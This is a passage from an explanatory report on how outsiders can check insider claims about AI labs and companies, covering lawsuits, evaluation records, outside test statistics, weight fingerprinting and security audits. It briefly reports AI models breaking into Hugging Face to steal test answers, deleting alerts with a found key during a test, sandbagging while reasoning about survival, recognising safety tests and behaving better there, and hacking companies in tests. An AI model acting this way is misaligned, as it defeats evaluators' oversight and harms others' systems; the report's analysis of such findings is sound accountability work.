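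In the first ruling, the judge decided only that the Security Statement would be misleading if the SEC's allegations were true. Some of those allegations looked weaker after discovery. In 2025 the SEC agreed in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds had assigned access by role and enforced password complexity during the relevant period, as the Security Statement described.

Even if the messages are genuine, the Security Statement could still be largely accurate. An engineer may be right that one remote-access system is insecure while the company follows its rules elsewhere. The SEC's concession that a practice existed also doesn't show that SolarWinds applied it to every system. To judge the statement's accuracy, an outsider would need to know on which systems the company broke its rules, for how long, and what share of all its systems these were.

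The SEC also had to show that the people it sued were at fault. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, Brown had not drafted the Security Statement, and the company had published it for customers almost a year before it sold shares to the public. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On November 20 the SEC dropped the case for good, saying only that it did so "in the exercise of its discretion" (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). Tannenbaum and Rudawski connect the decision to new enforcement priorities under a new administration. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether the Security Statement was true, and no court decided that question.

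### Aerojet Rocketdyne and promises to the government

If a company has cheated the federal government, the False Claims Act also lets an insider sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The suit starts under seal while the Justice Department investigates. The insider must describe the fraud in detail but can allege the company's knowledge in general terms. The 1995 Act's freeze on discovery does not apply.

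Brian Markus was a senior cybersecurity director at Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines for NASA and the Defense Department. He said he refused to sign documents stating that the company met the government's security rules, and that it fired him in September 2015. He sued the next month, claiming that Aerojet had won contracts by hiding how far short of the rules it fell. The Justice Department declined to take over the case in 2018, but Markus continued the suit.

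Aerojet's main defence was that it had told the agencies it did not fully comply, and they had given it contracts anyway. If the agencies had known the full extent of the shortfall, it was unlikely to have been material to them. Markus replied that the company had disclosed only part of the problem. A judge let his main claims proceed in 2019. In 2022 the judge rejected a separate claim about false certifications but ruled that a jury should decide whether Aerojet had obtained the contracts by fraud. The company settled for $9 million after the trial began, and Markus received $2.61 million of that, or 29 percent.

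The settlement included no finding of liability. It is some evidence for Markus's account, because companies seldom pay $9 million over a claim they are sure to defeat, but an innocent company might also pay to avoid the expense and risk of a trial. Markus was in a stronger position than a confidential witness because the court knew who he was and the promises he was talking about were in writing. A similar case could test an insider's claims about an AI lab that sells to the government if the lab's contract contains a specific promise about security or testing.

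### Mira Murati under oath

Lying under oath is a crime, so a witness who lies risks more than the damaged reputation a source might face for lying to a reporter. Opposing lawyers can also ask questions that a sympathetic interviewer might not, and compare the answers with documents. Their questions about who said what, and when, can expose honest mistakes as well as lies.

On May 6, 2026, the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the body that had failed to review the Bing test in India. A lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true as she understood it, and she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s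 words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

Her testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman and Kwon each told her, but only second-hand evidence of what the legal department had decided, because she relied on Kwon for that. Sworn testimony from Kwon, or an email from his department, would be much better evidence of the decision. Altman could also have misunderstood another lawyer, in which case he was wrong but did not lie. Her account is not evidence of a skipped review, since this model did get one.

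The New Yorker had already published the story and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The article and the testimony count as two sources only if the magazine got the story from documents or from someone other than Murati. The deposition clearly added that she was willing to repeat the story at the risk of prosecution for perjury.

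Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to harm Altman. But she criticised the board's 2023 decision to fire him, and she said her complaints about him were "completely management related". Someone trying to harm him would probably have made more serious complaints.

Reporters recorded only general answers from Altman and OpenAI. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to weaken a competitor of xAI, his own company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may well be true, but it is irrelevant to what Altman told Murati.

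Cross-examination produced more useful evidence when the lawyers asked about specific facts. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by saying he had no equity in OpenAI, and that Altman admitted to an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator. The judge stopped Molo from bringing up the New Yorker article. Molo also cited seven former OpenAI officials who had testified that Altman was not trustworthy, DW reported. Such opinions about a person's character are weaker evidence of what was said in a particular conversation than a message written that day.

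OpenAI's lawyers also used cross-examination. They got Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had criticised the company's approach to safety, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The comparison gave context for her criticism but did not contradict it.

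The jury found for OpenAI after less than two hours. It decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors did not have to decide whether Murati was right. Even a verdict on the substance might not have settled that question, because Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission as a nonprofit.

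### Devin Kim's claims against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In a lawsuit filed in a California court on June 9, 2026, he claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions. Kim also says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

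These allegations come from one side, and no court has tested them. Several would be easy to check. A calendar would show whether the presentation was scheduled, and Kim's emails would show what he complained about and when. The reason for the firing is harder to establish, though a draft of the dismissal letter that predates his complaints would be strong evidence against him.

A verdict might not show how xAI tested Grok, which is what matters most to outsiders. California's main whistleblower law generally protects an employee who reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, even if it was not. Kim could therefore win even if Grok's testing was lawful. He could also lose despite poor testing if Ba fired him for an unrelated reason. The documents the suit brings out may be more useful to outsiders than its result.

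### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Fraud rules already covered its private share sales, but section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 sets a stricter rule for public offerings. People who bought the public shares can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement, the document a company files before the offering. They do not have to prove that Anthropic knew the statement was false.

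This could make an insider's evidence much more useful. If the filing said that Anthropic had completed a particular test, an evaluator's log might be enough to show that it had not, and investors would not need to prove what the chief executive had heard. They would still have to describe the falsehood before getting discovery and show that their shares came from the offering. They must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and within three years of the offering. If the shares never fall below the offering price, investors have little or nothing to claim, so a false statement could go untested in court.

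As a public company, Anthropic must also keep reporting to investors, and outsiders can compare the dated statements in each report with an insider's account. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. OpenAI had filed for its own offering a few days earlier, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

Many of a company's statements to investors about safety are warnings. Anthropic warned in its filing that models it uses for coding, research and safety evaluations could hide misaligned behaviour, undermine oversight and gain unauthorised access to outside systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). A clear warning makes it harder for investors to say later that the company misled them. SolarWinds had told investors that its systems were vulnerable to attack by foreign governments, and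 the SEC's claim over its risk disclosures failed.

A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on this theory, because the company had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. An insider's dated record of an undisclosed incident could be the same kind of evidence against a lab. A record of an incident the lab had already made public would count for little, because, as Easterbrook noted in the Baxter case, companies need not disclose what everyone can already read. Anthropic, for example, had admitted before its offering that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests.

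### Why a true accusation can still lose

Investors can prove that a company said something false and still lose because the statement was not material. The Brazilian fraud at Baxter raised profits by about $33 million over three years, or 1.5 percent. Easterbrook compared this with the 5 percent threshold that securities lawyers often use as a rule of thumb, though he stressed that it is not a rule of law. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when an event may never happen, judges should weigh both its probability and its size.

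Measuring harm by shareholders' losses can make a serious safety failure look small. Suppose a skipped test adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cut a lab's value by 30 percent. The expected loss to shareholders is 0.3 percent of the lab's value (0.01 × 0.30). The accident might also kill thousands of people, but their deaths would enter the calculation only through their effect on the share price. Investors could answer that a company willing to lie about its tests may be lying about other things, which would matter to them much more than the test.

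Vague language protects companies too. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, while "we complete a ten-day hacking test before every release" is either true or false. A lab's lawyers have good reason to prefer the first sentence, so the threat of lawsuits may leave outsiders with fewer statements they can check.

Most securities suits that get past the early stages settle. Under the 1995 Act, the parties generally cannot seal the terms of the settlement, so outsiders can learn how much the company paid. They usually cannot read the documents that led it to settle, because courts often let companies keep discovery material confidential.

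## Evaluation records and tests repeated from outside

The best evidence about a disputed safety test is usually the records of the test, which seldom become public even when a court or regulator obtains them. Outsiders can still compare the lab's published documents, repeat the test on the public model, or examine the model's weights if the lab has released them. Knowing what the full records would contain helps outsiders judge how much of a claim these checks cover.

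### The records a test leaves

A large evaluation involves several teams and runs on expensive shared computers, so it normally leaves traces in more than one place. Many of these traces refer to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. Labs save many checkpoints and may test one while still training the next.

| Record | A claim it could confirm | How it could mislead |
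|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The lab ran fewer trials than it had planned | Teams change plans for good reasons, and someone can rewrite a plan after the test |
| Code history, a list of changes to the test software | Someone lowered the pass mark the day before launch | The change may have fixed a bug, and programmers can put false dates on their changes |
| Evaluation log | The model failed more often than the system card says | The log may cover only one of several runs, or the model may have cheated |
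| Checkpoint identifier, a name or a hash | The lab tested a different version from the one it released | A name like "latest" can refer to different files on different days, and a trivial edit changes a hash |
| Computing jobs, a list of what ran on which machines and when | A ten-day test stopped after three days | The job may have crashed and resumed under another name |
| Graders' notes | An expert judged an answer dangerous and a manager overruled the expert | Graders disagree, and a note may record a first impression |
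| Drafts of the system card | The lab removed a bad result before publication | Editors also remove results that turn out to be wrong |
| Minutes of the release decision | Executives knew that a test was unfinished | Minutes are short, and lawyers may have edited them |

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). A log of only the models' answers could show an excellent score, so someone would have to check the network records to find out where the answers came from.

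OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a coding model released that February, shows why the code history matters too. In one simulated break-in, the model set off too many alerts to complete the task. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the oversight in the test that had allowed this, the model no longer succeeded, and the card lists the scenario as a failure. An employee who had seen only the first log could honestly report that the company had changed a pass to a fail. The code history would show that OpenAI had fixed the test between the two results.

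Records kept by different teams are more convincing together than alone. A manager who wanted to hide a late test might be able to edit the log, but would also have to change the list of computing jobs and the messages between graders. Cryptography can help prove that nobody has altered a log, but not that the log was complete to begin with.

### A worked example

Suppose a former biology tester says that a lab ran its biology tests on an earlier checkpoint and finished them after deciding to release the model. Either of these two claims could be true without the other.

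Under the test plan, staff were supposed to use the version the lab intended to release. The log lists checkpoint 41, but the lab released checkpoint 47. Names can be unreliable, so an investigator should compare the hashes of the weight files. Some researchers already do this routinely. In the experiments for *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on how language models handle long texts, the software recomputes the hash of each weight file before loading the model and stops if one doesn't match.

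Different hashes would confirm that the lab tested another version, but not that the difference mattered. Between the two checkpoints, the lab might have taught the model neater formatting or a great deal of biology, and the training records would show which. Testing a slightly earlier version is fairly normal. Two outside organisations, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex, though outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it was representative.

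Executives met in California at 3 p.m. on June 12, and the last entry in the log is from 1 a.m. on June 13. Servers often keep time in UTC, and 1 a.m. UTC was 6 p.m. on June 12 in California. If the log uses UTC, the test ended three hours after the meeting, not ten. The computing jobs might show whether the model spent those hours on a large part of the test or only repeated a few questions that had failed to load.

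The graders' notes could instead show that the evaluation finished later. Experts often have to grade written biology answers by hand, and if they finished grading on June 16, the executives could not have known the final score on June 12. A June 11 draft of the system card that already contained a biology score would suggest that they did know it, unless someone had left in a figure from the previous model's card.

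The minutes matter most because they show what the executives decided. If the executives approved the release without conditions, the tester is right about the timing. If they approved it subject to the biology results and met again on June 17, the tests finished before the final decision. A tester who left the lab on June 13 might never have heard of the second meeting.

The claim would be most serious if the lab had trained the model on much more biology after checkpoint 41, never repeated the tests and approved the release unconditionally. An auditor with access to all these records could probably settle the claim within days. Most outsiders have only the published card, which may give the score without the checkpoint or the dates.

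### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Published documents are sometimes enough to support a serious complaint. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, Sam Altman wrote that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, compared the framework with what OpenAI had published about the launch and concluded that OpenAI had released the model without required safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the group was right, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks.

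OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the system card that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

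This reply greatly narrowed the dispute, because OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards, not that it had them. One remaining disagreement is about the meaning of the framework, which anyone can read. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. That is a good objection, since a clarification published with the model it exempts is weak evidence of what the rule meant before. OpenAI may have read the rule this way all along, and an internal memo written before the company knew the model's results could show that.

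The other disagreement is about whether the model had long-range autonomy. Outsiders can't settle this from the published documents. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But an improved model could still fall short of the level OpenAI had set, so an outsider would need to see that level and the scores on the substitute tests. An employee who had seen those scores could add much more to the complaint than someone who had only read the framework.

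California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan returned to the dispute in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and reported no official finding. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models responsible for the break-in "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI can hardly use its February defence for them. But they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what that model could do.

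Several safety experts also told Nolan that the newer models seemed to have reached "critical", the highest level in the framework, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the definition covers exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face met that requirement. OpenAI did not say whether it thought the models had reached that level.

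### Fifteen failures in 300 trials

An outsider can also test the public model. Suppose a system card reports that a model gives dangerous help in response to 2 percent of harmful requests, and an insider says that the lab understated the figure. An outsider sends the model 300 harmful requests and counts 15 failures, when a 2 percent rate would produce about 6 (300 × 0.02). If the true rate is 2 percent and the trials are independent, the probability of 15 or more failures is:

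P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(300, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(300−k), for k = 15 to 300, ≈ 0.0012

Here C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 300 trials fail. The probability is about 0.1 percent, so bad luck is a very poor explanation. The outsider's own estimate of the failure rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 percent.

The calculation assumes that the card's figure is exact. If the lab had seen 2 failures in only 100 trials, its own estimate would be very uncertain. The two sets of trials combined would have 17 failures in 400, and if these fell at random, the lab would get two or fewer of them about 16 percent of the time. The trials also may not be independent. An outsider who tried 30 requests ten times each could get all 15 failures from two requests that the model handles badly. Finally, someone who checks 50 accurate figures has about a 6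 percent chance of finding at least one discrepancy as unlikely as this.

Even if the statistics are sound, the outsider may have run a different test from the lab's. The lab may have updated the model since publishing the card, so that the public is using another checkpoint. The requests may also differ. Say the model fails on 8 percent of hard requests and 0.5 percent of easy ones:

lab, with 20% hard requests: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2%

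outsider, with 60% hard requests: 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 5%

Both figures are correct and describe the same model. An outside test can also find a lower error rate than the lab reported. OpenAI used difficult cases to test GPT-5.3-Codex for disallowed content, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. An outsider who sent ordinary requests should therefore expect a lower error rate than the system card reports, and finding one would not show that the card was accurate.

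Filters can also change the result. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex send some high-risk requests to a less capable model, so an outsider who tries to measure GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability may be measuring the other model's. If the lab tested its model without filters and an outsider finds more failures than the lab did with the filters on, the discrepancy is harder to explain innocently.

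Small choices about settings and scoring can greatly change the result of an evaluation. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would have an 81 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.9^16), but an outsider who tried once would probably see it fail. When the model gave up on one of Irregular's challenges, the testers made it continue. On one set of biology questions, it refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 8.3 percent of the time. OpenAI counts such responses as successes when it decides whether a model has a dangerous ability, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. An outsider might well mark them wrong.

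Sometimes a lab runs only part of a test. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a public test of whether a model can break into web applications, because of technical problems. It reported a score of 90 percent on those 34. The score on all 40 could be anywhere from about 77 to 92 percent, depending on how the model did on the other six. If an outsider ran the full test and the model scored 80 percent, that would be no reason to accuse OpenAI of exaggerating.

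The 0.1 percent is therefore the probability of the outsider's result if the card is accurate and the two tests are equivalent. To judge the insider's claim, the outsider needs the probability of that result if the card is accurate but the tests may differ, which is much higher. Suppose a discrepancy this large would turn up 80 percent of the time if the lab had understated the rate, and 40 percent of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the outsider's probability that the lab understated the rate from 20 percent to 33 percent. Using 0.1 percent in place of the 40 percent would raise it above 99 percent, which is far too confident.

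An outsider repeating a lab's test on a new model can check their version of the test by also running it on an older model, if the lab still offers that model and reported its score on the same test. If the outsider's test reproduces the published result for the older model but finds more than twice the published failure rate for the new one, differences in prompts or scoring are less likely to explain the gap. Publishing the prompts and settings lets the lab point out a specific mistake instead of dismissing the whole test.

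Repeating a test can't show how the lab behaved. In the biology example, an outsider might find that the released model gives no dangerous help even if the lab finished its tests too late. The lab may have been lucky, or it may have fixed the problem afterwards.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can detect when they are being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models often can, and that a model that detects a test may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in everyday use.

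If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, both the lab's figure and the outsider's could be too low. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test and fails 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises the lab's test 90 percent of the time, the lab measures a failure rate of 2 percent (0.10 × 20%). If the outsider's requests look more natural and the model recognises them as a test only 75 percent of the time, the outsider measures 5 percent (0.25 × 20%). The model might fail 20 percent of the time with real users, so the outsider's figure would be closer to the truth than the lab's but still far too low. The two figures could differ in this way even if the lab reported its result honestly.

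Outsiders who see only a model's answers often can't tell whether it suspected it was being tested. Testers with more access can read the reasoning it writes down. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening. Outsiders can make their tests look more like ordinary work, since unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test. They could also ask users to donate real conversations, although those who agree may not be typical users. The lab's records of everyday use are better evidence. An insider who has seen a model behave worse in everyday use than in the lab's tests may know something that no outside test would find.

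A model may also hide what it can do. Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. A low biology score from an outside test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A high score is more reliable, because a model can't easily answer correctly without knowing the subject.

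### Huawei's Pangu model

If a lab releases a model's weights, outsiders can examine the model itself. On June 30, 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, or weights. Huawei claimed to have trained it from scratch, but four days after the release a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis concluding that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by its competitor Alibaba. The alleged method was upcycling, which means using an existing model's weights to start a larger one and then training it further.

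Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out HonestAGI's method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing four grids of numbers that control how the model relates words to one another. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each grid, a very simple measure of how spread out its numbers are, which gave four curves running through the layers of each model. They then calculated the correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

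The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most pairs of models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also examined models whose history was known, including one that Alibaba had openly upcycled from an earlier Qwen model, and found that the curves had kept much of their shape.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI, and Alibaba did not immediately comment. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

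*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that critics thought standard deviations were not enough to show that two models were related. A standard deviation reduces a grid of millions of numbers to one, so two very different grids can have the same value. Curves that change gradually from layer to layer can also resemble each other without a common origin. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, so 0.927 looks less exceptional than the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests.

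The measure is good enough to justify an investigation, but a high score for one pair of models doesn't prove copying. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) proposed a more demanding method and compared the two on a benchmark for detecting copied models. The new method was the first to get perfect scores on that benchmark.

Zhang's method uses the table in which a model stores a row of numbers for each word or piece of a word it knows. If one model comes from another, the columns of the two tables should still correspond, even if someone has shuffled them. Zhang looks for the ordering that makes them match best and calculates a score *c*, which can be at most the number of columns, *n*. An approximate upper limit on the probability *p* that unrelated models would match this well is:

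ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c²/2

The first term allows for the *n*! possible orderings. In one experiment, Zhang gave a Qwen model with 896 columns a new vocabulary and trained it on 3.28 billion tokens (pieces of text). The score was about 180, which makes *p* around 10^−4750. Models that Zhang trained on the same data from different random starting points showed no significant match, so the method can distinguish copied weights from similar training. The method doesn't show which model came first, and Zhang's paper lists Pangu Pro MoE among the models of "unclear origin".

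A self-described Huawei employee supported the accusation in an anonymous account on GitHub. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*, the writer said that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken other companies' weights, first from Qwen 2.5 and then from DeepSeek-V3. The writer also reported hearing from colleagues that the team tried to hide traces of the Qwen model, partly by training on "dirty data". The writer's employment at Huawei was unconfirmed.

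The account and the similarity score agree, but they may not be independent. HonestAGI's page, *LLM Fingerprint*, cited insider claims posted in its own discussion section as consistent with its findings. Anyone who had read the analysis could have written an account to match it. The DeepSeek allegation is more useful because it goes beyond the Qwen comparison. It concerns a larger model with 718 billion parameters, and anyone with that model's weights could compare them with DeepSeek's.

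HonestAGI also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, and Huawei said it followed open-source licences and labelled such code. But companies can train separate models with the same code. Huawei's earliest checkpoints and training logs would be much better evidence of whether Huawei built its model from Qwen, because a model built from Qwen would resemble it from the beginning, while one trained from scratch starts with random numbers.

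The Pangu dispute was about where a model came from, and even proof of copying would not show whether Huawei had skipped a safety test. But released weights also let outsiders run safety tests on a known checkpoint, with no company filter and no updates between trials. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies keep those weights private.

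## Security claims and records kept by other organisations

Insiders have warned for years that someone might steal the weights that OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) describes a memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a programme manager at OpenAI, sent to the board after a hacker had broken into the company. He argued that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The memo is good evidence that he warned the board, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's security was inadequate.

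In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One of their claims, which is fairly easy to check, is that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. Both statements can be true, so to judge how serious the problem was, an outsider would need to know how many people could open the shared repository and what was in it.

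### What security records cover

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | Who could open a system or file on a given day | Whether they needed to, and whether anyone did |
| Login records | Who opened it, and when | Who was really using a shared or stolen account |
| Penetration test report | The weaknesses that hired testers found by trying to break in | Weaknesses they missed, and systems they had no permission to test |
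| SOC 2 report | An outside auditor's opinion of the controls on a particular system | The state of every other system |
| Exception approval | That a manager knowingly let someone depart from a security rule, and for how long | Departures that nobody asked permission for |
| Incident ticket | When an alert came in, who handled it and what they decided | Incidents that set off no alert |

An access list would be the best evidence for the claim about OpenAI's code, and login records would show whether anyone had misused their access. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which a log of his searches could confirm or refute. Even a conviction would be weak evidence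 about the security of the code repository, because someone who works in the building can hide a recording device even if the company protects its code well.

A lab may respond to a claim that its security is weak by citing a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is an American accounting standard for examining how a company protects the systems and data it handles for customers. A Type 1 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

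Suppose an engineer says that hundreds of people can copy a lab's weights but don't need that access, and the lab produces a clean Type 2 report. The report could be valid and the engineer still right. The report may cover the service that the lab sells to businesses but not the research computers that hold the weights, or the period it covers may have ended in June, before the engineer saw the problem in August. The auditor may also have tested only whether a manager approved each person's access, a test the lab would pass even if its managers approved everyone.

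Auditors usually check only a sample, too. If 5 percent of a lab's access approvals broke its rules and the auditor looked at 25 of them, the probability of finding no violation would be:

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

An auditor who finds a few violations can list them and still give a favourable opinion. An outsider should ask for the report's scope, dates and list of exceptions before treating it as a rebuttal of the engineer's claim. Companies generally show these details only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

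When an insider says that managers knew about a problem, exception approvals and incident tickets are more useful than a certificate, which describes how the controls are supposed to work. An exception approval with a manager's name on it shows that someone decided to go without a control.

### Why publishing the evidence can do harm

Publishing security records can help attackers commit the theft that the insider is worried about. They could learn how to get in from a penetration test report, whom to bribe or trick from an access list, and where the rules don't apply from a file of exceptions. A lab may therefore have an excellent reason to refuse to publish these records, but a lab with something to hide would give the same reason, so outsiders can't tell from the refusal which kind of lab they are dealing with.

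A confidential reviewer can reduce this problem by reading the records in private and publishing only the finding. For example, the reviewer might write that 640 people could copy the weights on June 1, although the lab's policy allowed 60. That would confirm the engineer's claim and give an attacker very little useful information. The reviewer could withhold more specific details until the lab had fixed the weakness. Software companies already expect people who find flaws in their products to delay publication in this way.

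But outsiders then have to trust the reviewer, whom the lab has often chosen and may be paying. They can judge the result better if the reviewer also publishes the question the lab asked, the dates covered, and any records the lab refused to provide.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a prominent hacker known as Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020, a few months after a teenager and his accomplices hijacked the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, fired him in January 2022. That July, Zatko sent disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The Washington Post and CNN made them public on August 23.

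Several of his claims were numbers that someone with access to Twitter's systems could check. He said that about half of the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated software, that about half of its staff could reach the live systems and the user data in them, and that about a third of employees' computers had automatic security updates turned off. He also said Twitter had roughly one security incident a week serious enough to report to a government agency.

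Zatko also said that Twitter had never kept the promise to protect users' data that it made in a 2011 settlement with the FTC. He accused executives of misleading the board and said that India's government had forced Twitter to hire its agents. He argued that executives had little reason to count bots but could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing daily users. Twitter said that bots were under 5 percent of its "monetizable" daily users, but that measure was already meant to exclude bots. The figure could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how many bots were on the site.

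Zatko supplied about 200 pages of material, consisting of an 84-page complaint and exhibits. It included emails with Agrawal and a report Zatko had written for the company after it fired him. The public versions had redactions, and he gave the evidence on foreign agents separately to the Justice Department and the Senate's intelligence committee. These measures protected sensitive information but left the public unable to check some of his most serious claims. The Post noted that he offered little hard documentary evidence about bots.

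One of Zatko's examples shows how a true number can mislead. According to the complaint, executives told a board committee that 92 percent of employees' computers had security software installed, but did not add that the software had found a third of the machines to be insecure. The slides and the software's reports from that month would show whether he was right, without anyone having to decide whether Zatko or Agrawal was more trustworthy.

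Twitter said it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and called his account "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies". It also said that only engineering and product staff with a business reason could use the live systems, and that it could block computers with outdated software from connecting to sensitive ones. Both replies are consistent with his figures. Zatko told senators that about half of Twitter's employees were engineers and that engineers got access by default, so that rule could have given about half the company access.

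Zatko had run security for 14 months, so he bore some responsibility for the problems and had a motive to blame others. He was also one of the few people whose job was to see all the figures. Shortly before he made his disclosures, Twitter had agreed to pay him about $7.75 million to compensate him for lost pay. The payment was not an admission that he was right, and the agreement left him free to go to the authorities.

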